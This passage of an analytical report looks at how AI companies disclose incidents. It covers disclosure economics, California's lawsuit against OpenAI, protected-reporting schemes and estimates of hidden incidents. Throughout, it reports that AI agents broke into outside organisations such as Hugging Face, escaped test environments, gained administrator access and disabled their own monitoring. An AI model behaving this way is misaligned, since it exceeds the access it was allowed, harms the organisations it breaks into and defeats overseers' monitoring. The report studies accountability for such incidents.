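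The price falls after exposure were statistically distinguishable from zero, unlike those after disclosure. The gaps in severity and estimated damage are weaker evidence, especially as so few companies estimated their damage. The average fall within a month was larger, at 4.83%, when Amir and colleagues counted only companies that had stayed silent for at least 14 days. This cut-off may be fairer than the two-day one to companies that were still investigating.

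Researchers concluded that companies tend to announce mild attacks and withhold severe ones. Their reasoning comes from a 1985 model by Dye, in which investors cannot tell a company with no bad news from one that is hiding it, so they mark down every silent company slightly. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a silent company is hiding an attack, and a hidden attack typically costs 3% of a company's value. Investors then mark down each silent company by 0.3%, so a manager gains by announcing an attack that would lower the price by 0.2% and by withholding one that would lower it by 2%.

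The researchers used the same logic to estimate how strongly investors must suspect an attack before managers disclose it. They assumed that losses from disclosed attacks were spread evenly between zero and the worst loss a manager would disclose, which makes the worst loss twice the average, or 1.44%. At that loss, the manager does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so the investors' suspicion multiplied by 3.56% must equal 1.44%, which gives a suspicion of 40%.

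That 40% is investors' estimate of the chance that an attack has already happened. It is separate from p, the chance that an undisclosed attack will become public, which Dye's model assumes to be zero.

In the simpler model, a company would stay silent if it thought the chance of exposure, p, was less than D/L, where D is the fall after disclosure and L is the fall after exposure. If D is 0.72% and L is 3.56%, the threshold is about 20%.

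This figure is uncertain because the withheld attacks seem to have been worse, and announcing them promptly would probably have cost more than 0.72%. By the companies' own estimates, withheld attacks did about 2.9 times as much damage, relative to market value, as disclosed ones. If D rises in proportion, it becomes about 2.1% and the threshold about 59%. But the true average fall after disclosure could be close to zero, which would put the threshold close to zero too. The study therefore gives better evidence that companies hid some serious attacks than of exactly when hiding one is financially worthwhile.

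The researchers also suspected underreporting because listed companies had disclosed only about 300 attacks in six years, while Verizon had counted more than 20,000 data breaches. But the comparison is rough, because Verizon's figure covered the whole US private sector, including unlisted companies.

### Privately held AI companies

OpenAI was privately held when it kept the 2023 theft quiet, and so was Fireworks when intruders got into its systems. Private companies have no daily share price to fall, but bad news still drives away customers and staff and weakens the confidence of investors, who may hear it in private. The damage can also be concentrated around a fundraising round, when delaying the news by a few weeks could be worth a great deal. Companies do not always act on this incentive, since Fireworks disclosed its intrusions while it was in talks to raise money.

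In the study, each company was deciding whether to disclose an attack on itself. When an AI company's model breaks into another organisation's system, that organisation may have its own logs and reasons to speak, which raises p. It may also demand compensation, which raises L. Close attention from outsiders probably has a similar effect. The companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts following them, and researchers and journalists watch the leading AI developers closely. By that reasoning, an obscure supplier has more to gain from silence than OpenAI does.

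The rules for listed companies have changed as well, since the SEC's four-day filing rule took effect in 2023.

Later research identifies other risks but doesn't give a better threshold. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that had withheld an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on the news before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report. This suggests a clear duty to report changes how managers behave, although the study measured their trading, not whether they disclosed.

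Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* studied companies whose first hack had become public. The market reacted only briefly, but the attacks affected company policies for up to five years. A one-month fall in the share price may therefore understate the cost.

### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI now faces some of the costs that L stands for. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other break-ins by OpenAI's agents. He accuses them of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also accuses them of creating a public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains as interference with rights that a community shares.

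The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly promised the public robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that the company continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

In this part of the case, the state's theory is that a company that has assured the public about its safeguards can mislead people by continuing to give those assurances after learning they are untrue. The theory does not depend on a duty to report incidents, which SB 53 did not impose for the Hugging Face attack. To prove it, the state would need dated public statements and evidence of what OpenAI knew when it made them. OpenAI could answer that a safeguard's failure does not necessarily make an earlier, honest description of it false.

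The state also complains about OpenAI's response to the investigative subpoena it served on 30 September, 47 days before suing. It alleges that OpenAI had produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the scale of the problem was unclear because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

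Forty-seven days is not long to answer a large demand for documents, and companies often hand them over in batches. A thin first response could reflect slow lawyers or a dispute over the scope of the request. Those explanations are weaker for a list of known incidents, because OpenAI had spent the summer reviewing its agents' activity and knew enough to tell the state that it had lost control of those agents more than 80 times.

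OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its new disclosure framework (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

This lawsuit names only OpenAI, though Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Similar failures at other companies would not show that OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

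The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements, and reach a much larger sum. Even so, an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably worry the company more than the penalties.

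These are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK) described the filing. *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* (Reuters), published after Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, mentions no further step in court.

The case could bring out more incidents whatever its result. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. A coalition of state attorneys general has separately called on OpenAI to protect from retaliation employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Both steps make it riskier for OpenAI to rely on its employees' silence.

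### The federal inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, according to Axios.

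An inquiry changes the risk of staying silent, because a company that could lawfully have told the public nothing may commit a crime if it misleads an investigator. The inquiry itself is not a finding of wrongdoing.

### When silence becomes a crime

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The FTC was then investigating the company's security after a 2014 breach, and Sullivan testified to the agency under oath in November 2016. Ten days later he learned that hackers had broken in again and taken data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driving licence numbers.

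Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme. In return, they signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC, which still had an open investigation. It disclosed the breach in November 2017, after a new chief executive took over and the company investigated.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing that someone has committed a serious crime, failing to report it and taking an active step to conceal it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

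The prosecution relied on the open investigation, the false agreements and the effort to present a theft as a routine reward. Failing to make a public announcement was not enough for either offence. OpenAI made no public announcement in 2023, but its executives told the staff and the board, and no account describes a false record or a misled investigator. California's complaint about the subpoena differs from both cases because it is a civil allegation that OpenAI withheld information the state had demanded.

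The Uber case also shows that the company and the person making the decision can face different risks. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the states over the breach. Sullivan faced prison, while the chief executive at the time of the payment to the hackers was not charged. The case gives security chiefs a personal reason to insist on disclosure, even when silence looks cheaper for the company. But it could also make security staff reluctant to write anything down, or encourage them to leave the decision to lawyers.

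### Whether punishment discourages candour

The case for lenient treatment is that outsiders often depend on a company to report its own failures. If an honest report leads to a lawsuit, the next company may look less carefully for failures or disclose less. Timothy Laseter of the Darden School made this point about the bill that members of Congress introduced after OpenAI's announcement.

California's lawsuit gives the argument some support. The state drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures, according to KPBS. The Associated Press reports that these include the October report that agents had disabled their monitoring and OpenAI's later research on how hard capable models are to supervise. OpenAI published the October report under a voluntary framework, and the state cited it in the lawsuit the following month. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably advise against publishing a similar report.

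Amir and his colleagues wrote in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that listed companies usually justify silence about an attack by calling it immaterial, but that the true reason is probably fear of the lawsuits that almost automatically follow disclosure.

Their data also contain a reason for doubt. They used being in a high-tech industry as a sign of high litigation risk, and 22% of the disclosed attacks were at high-tech companies, compared with 9% of the withheld ones. Perhaps companies that expect lawsuits are more afraid of being caught hiding something. The researchers acknowledge that high-tech companies may instead be better at finding and fixing attacks.

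The decision model helps reconcile these views by separating penalties for an incident from penalties for delay in disclosing it. A penalty for the incident applies whether the company discloses it or someone else exposes it, so it raises both D and L. A penalty for delay raises only L. The table shows the earlier example with a $20 million penalty of either kind. It also assumes that protected reporting would reduce the cost of coming forward from $10 million to $4 million.

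| Rule | D ($ million) | L ($ million) | Silent if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Penalty for late disclosure | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Penalty for the incident, however it comes out | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Protected reporting | 4 | 30 | 13% |
| Protected reporting and a penalty for lateness | 4 | 50 | 8% |

Punishing a company for the incident itself gives it a reason to stay silent in many more cases. Punishment may still be worthwhile, because it gives companies more reason to prevent break-ins. Complete immunity would remove that incentive and could leave an organisation harmed by someone else's careless test to cover its own losses.

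### The example of aviation

US aviation has used protected reporting since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can describe a mistake or a near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so the reports do not go straight to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish the people who write them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many reports in a searchable public database.

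A person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline can normally avoid a civil penalty if it promptly reports and corrects its own violation. The airline generally has to report before the FAA learns of the violation, so it has a reason to report quickly.

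An incident reporting system like aviation's could let AI developers describe escapes from test environments to a body that had no power to fine them. Other developers could then learn about a fault without waiting for a lawsuit. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, which has many pilots and flights. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers might easily guess which one had reported a distinctive incident.

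The main objection to protecting reports without requiring them is that companies can still choose to stay silent. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of being exposed and, even with protection, reporting it costs the company $4 million, while silence has an expected cost of $3 million. The company stays silent. A duty to report, with a $20 million penalty for lateness, raises the expected cost of silence to $5 million, so the company reports.

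In aviation, aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. Protected reporting mostly covers the far more common errors and near misses that might otherwise go unnoticed. Voluntary reports about AI could work the same way for harmless events such as OpenAI's lake file. A break-in at another organisation is closer to an accident, so it fits better under a compulsory rule.

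A law can keep a company's report from being used against it without excusing the conduct the report describes. CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, takes roughly this approach. It requires companies to report incidents but generally bars governments from basing enforcement on information obtained solely through those reports. Governments can still use evidence from other sources. If California adopted a similar rule for AI incidents, a developer could report a break-in without the report becoming the basis for a lawsuit, and the state could still sue if its own investigation showed that the testing was reckless.

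Services Australia would not have learned from a confidential report to a regulator that its website needed repair, so the protection should apply only if the developer also warns anyone whose systems its model has entered.

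## How many incidents stay unknown

The effect of a reporting rule depends partly on how many incidents companies now withhold, which nobody outside the companies knows. Partial counts include the episodes that have surfaced, California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, and a study of company filings.

### The incidents that surfaced

The table lists the main incidents at AI companies since 2023. The lag is the time from the day the company learned of an incident to the day anyone made it public.

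| Episode | Happened | Company knew | Became public | Lag in days | Made public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, forum intrusion | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | At least 431 | Journalists with inside sources |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT leak | 20 March 2023 | 20 March 2023 | 24 March 2023 | 4 | Company |
| Meta, flaw exposing prompts | Start unknown | 26 December 2024 | Mid-July 2025 | About 200 | Researcher |
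| DeepSeek, open database | Start unknown | January 2025, day unknown | 29 January 2025 | Unknown, probably 9 or fewer | Researchers |
| xAI, leaked key | By 2 March 2025 | 2 March 2025 (one employee) | By 1 May 2025 | At most 60 | Researcher, then a journalist |
| OpenAI, theft at Mixpanel | By 9 November 2025 | Soon after 9 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | At most 17 | Company |
| OpenAI, six misalignment reports | From October 2025 | 16 April to 9 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 38 to 153 | Company |
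| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026, day unknown | 9 September 2026 | 9 to 39 | Company |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From May 2026 | Weeks before publication | 4 September 2026 | Unknown, at least about 14 | Researchers and journalists |
| OpenAI, Services Australia | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 | At least 43 | Victim |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | 1, for OpenAI's part | Victim, then company |
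| Anthropic, three break-ins | By July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 6 | Company |
| OpenAI, break-in at a website | By July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 6 | Company |
| Meta, break-in at one company | By July 2026 | Late July 2026 | 5 August 2026 | Unknown, probably about a week | Unclear |
| Google, three break-ins | By July 2026 | End of July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | About 49 | Journalists |
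| OpenAI, disabled monitors | 3 and 6 October 2026 | The same days | 20 October 2026 | 17 and 14 | Company |
| Fireworks AI, second intrusion | 24 October 2026 | 24 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 16 | Company |

Only seven of the 17 rows have exact lags. In all seven, the company announced the incident itself or, in the Hugging Face case, its own part in it. None of the seven incidents that outsiders revealed has an exact lag, although the figure for Meta's flaw is nearly exact. Companies that publish their own account usually say when they discovered the problem, but those exposed by someone else have less reason to, because the date would show how long they had stayed silent.

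A median of the exact lags would therefore describe only incidents that companies chose to announce. It would also depend on whether OpenAI's six September reports count as one episode or six.

Reuters wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI and other AI companies had often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The dates of most 2026 incidents in the table fit that description, but OpenAI and Anthropic announced some incidents within a week.

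### What the table leaves out

The table includes only incidents that became public, so it cannot show what share of incidents companies withhold. Its lags also understate how long companies stay silent, because it leaves out incidents that are still secret.

Suppose a company has ten incidents. It announces five after 7 days each, outsiders expose two after 100 days, and three are still secret after 400 days. The company has withheld five of the ten, and the average delay across all ten is already more than 143 days and still growing. The public sees only seven incidents, with an average delay of about 34 days, and might conclude that the company withheld two of the seven.

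Recent incidents are the most likely to still be unknown. If a company discovered a breach in July 2026 and kept it quiet for as long as OpenAI kept the forum intrusion quiet, the public would not hear of it until autumn 2027. The shorter lags in the 2026 rows are therefore weak evidence that companies are disclosing incidents faster.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Prompt, uncontroversial announcements may be under-represented because journalists and researchers write more about long silences than about routine notices. Collecting old company notices could correct for this, but it would not reveal incidents that are still secret.

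Amir, Levi and Livne's study of attacks on listed companies has the same limitation, because it could include a withheld attack only after outsiders had discovered it.

### California's figure of 80

California's lawsuit reveals some of one company's hidden incidents, but the state has described its figure in different ways. The state's complaint refers to losses of control during testing. In a statement quoted by Reuters, Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", while The Vanguard (2026) quotes his office calling it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents".

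The last version sounds the most serious but has the least support. International Business Times UK notes that the figure of 80 refers to cases OpenAI reported, not to separately confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint's introduction does not explain what OpenAI counted as losing control.

The number depends heavily on that rule. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack, which the state counts as one incident. OpenAI's publicly known episodes of 2026 can be counted in at least two ways:

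| Episode | Grouped by episode | Each target counted |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and four accounts at other services | 1 | 5 |
| Website in Irregular's tests | 1 | 1 |
| German wiki | 1 | 1 |
| RubyGems | 1 | 1 |
| Five Australian public bodies | 1 | 5 |
| Six reports of September | 6 | 6 |
| Disabled monitors in October | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 21 |

Both totals leave out episodes for which OpenAI gave no number, such as when its agents probed US government sites. They also mix intrusions with much milder events, such as those in the September reports. If OpenAI used a similarly broad definition when it answered the state, many of the 80 may have harmed nobody.

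OpenAI neither accepts nor rejects the figure in its response to the lawsuit, as quoted by the Associated Press. A company being sued has reasons not to discuss such a figure, whether or not it is right.

The state says OpenAI had made 27 incidents public, which is about a third of 80, but the real proportion could be lower. The 27 may include cases that were not losses of control "during testing", such as those in October when agents working inside the company disabled their monitors. KPBS reports that the state's figure also exceeds the number of incidents outside researchers have found.

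A list of every loss of control would resolve most of the uncertainty if it gave the date, the type of system reached and whether that system belonged to someone else. It would not need to name those affected.

The figure of eighty losses of control cannot be used to compare OpenAI with competitors such as Anthropic, which counted a different kind of event. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for events of a particular severity and publicly reported four break-ins.

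### Incidents in company filings

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) looked for incidents in the reports that listed companies must file with the SEC. They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports. The database covers many kinds of harm besides security failures, and it had 1,389 records of incidents dated between 2019 and 2026.

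The researchers then tried to link each incident to a company listed in the United States. They excluded 243 incidents involving private companies, 400 in which they could not identify the organisation with enough confidence, and 398 involving only individuals or generic actors. They also excluded 41 involving foreign-listed or delisted companies. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies. More than half of these incidents were at Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google.

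For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description that identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A resulting lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, without identifying the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
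| A general warning about the same type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer false legal advice. The incident would go in the top row if a filing describes it, in the second if the filing mentions only the customer's lawsuit, and in the third if the filing warns that chatbots can produce inaccurate answers. A general warning about "technology risks" would not be specific enough, so the incident would go in the last row.

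The general warnings were often only loosely related to what had happened. In 84 cases the filing mentioned both the type of technology and the type of harm, but in 194 it mentioned only one. Such warnings have become common. In a sample of more than 30,000 filings, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many passages were generic.

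The seven incidents in the top two rows mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving-car company. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by chatbots or other generative AI could be identified in a filing.

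The count of seven is slightly uncertain. A second coder who checked a sample of the incidents disagreed with the original classification of all three incidents in the second row, so Chincholikar and Chawla put the true number between five and seven. They also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents from the bottom two rows, without using search terms, and found no disclosure they had missed. With a sample of that size, the error rate could still be as high as about 7%, but even then roughly nine in ten of the 307 incidents would be unidentifiable.

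Every incident in the study was already public because the database draws on media reports, so the results do not mean that companies concealed 98% of their AI incidents. Many incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, and companies may have discussed others on their websites or in calls with investors, which the study did not search. In 22 cases, the company had only hosted someone else's content or had no clear role. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period, and the researchers say their results do not show that any company broke the law.

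The study shows how little an investor could learn about known incidents from filings alone. It cannot detect incidents that the media never reported, and because it excludes private companies, it leaves out most of what happened at developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It found no clear sign that companies were more likely to disclose severe incidents. Two of the 42 severe incidents appeared in filings, compared with four of the 215 mildest, but with so few disclosures the study could have missed even a large difference.

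### Estimating the total from two lists

Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total by comparing two incomplete lists, a method first used to count animals. In an example with invented numbers, companies report 20 incidents in a year, outsiders independently find 15, and 5 are on both lists.

The companies reported 5 of the 15 incidents that outsiders found, or one third. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 20 reports are one third of the total, which gives:

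20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two lists together contain 30 different incidents (20 + 15 − 5), so the estimate implies that another 30 are unknown to the public.

The calculation works only if appearing on one list does not change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. At AI companies it often does, because an outsider's discovery puts the incident on the company's list too. For example, OpenAI confirmed the German wiki activity after Reuters reported it, and Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins after a newspaper report.

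The estimate comes out too low when companies confirm incidents because outsiders have published them. Suppose the outsiders in the example publish their findings, and the companies then confirm 6 of the 10 incidents they had not reported. The companies' list grows to 26 and the overlap to 11, so the estimate falls to 26 × 15 / 11, or about 35. If the companies confirm all 10, the estimate falls to 30 × 15 / 15 = 30, which counts only the incidents already public and misses the other 30.

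Some incidents are also much easier to find than others. California alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this, but anyone could read the agents' messages on the German wiki. If both lists mostly contain conspicuous incidents, they overlap more than they would if all incidents were equally easy to find, which again makes the estimate too low.

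Other problems can make the estimate too high by reducing the overlap. Researchers have little reason to investigate an incident that a company has already announced. Analysts may also miss that two reports describe the same event, an easy mistake when companies do not name the organisations their models broke into. Small numbers add to the uncertainty. If the overlap in the original example were 4 instead of 5, the estimate would be 75.

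Researchers could partly correct the largest of these errors by including an incident on the companies' list only if the company decided to report it before learning that outsiders knew. To do this, they would need to know when the company learned of each incident and when it decided to publish, and those dates are often missing for incidents that outsiders exposed.

Existing databases cannot simply serve as the two lists. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the AI Incident Database had collected 1,140 publicly disclosed incidents, while a mostly automated tracker run by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, was adding about 330 reports a month. A single news story can put an incident in both, so their overlap is little help in estimating how many incidents never reached the news. The non-profit MITRE runs a site where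 companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems. Its records might depend less on news coverage, but to use them, outsiders would need to know at least how many of those attacks were already public.

### What official data will add

California's first anonymised summary of the reports it receives under SB 53 is due on 1 January 2027. It will probably add little to the count, because the law did not require even the Hugging Face attack to be reported. The summary could list no critical safety incidents for 2026 and still be consistent with every break-in in the table of episodes.

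Later summaries could be more informative if legislators adopt the wider definition that the governor's experts recommended. The number of reports would then probably jump in the first year, even if models behaved no worse. Reports to the EU's AI Office may already cover a wider range of events, since the European Commission received one about the German wiki, but those reports are not public.

Reports can also rise because companies have become more willing to make them. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields showing that the recorded incident rate depended heavily on incentives and on whether people could report confidentially. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from such industries and discusses near misses and voluntary channels as well as thresholds for compulsory reporting. Official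 counts would be easier to interpret if they separated these categories, because companies can choose whether to use a voluntary channel.

Regulators, unlike outsiders, see confidential reports with names and dates, so they could also match those reports against incidents found by researchers, journalists and victims. California's summary could then include, without identifying anyone, the number of incidents that were already public when the company reported them and the typical time between discovery and report.
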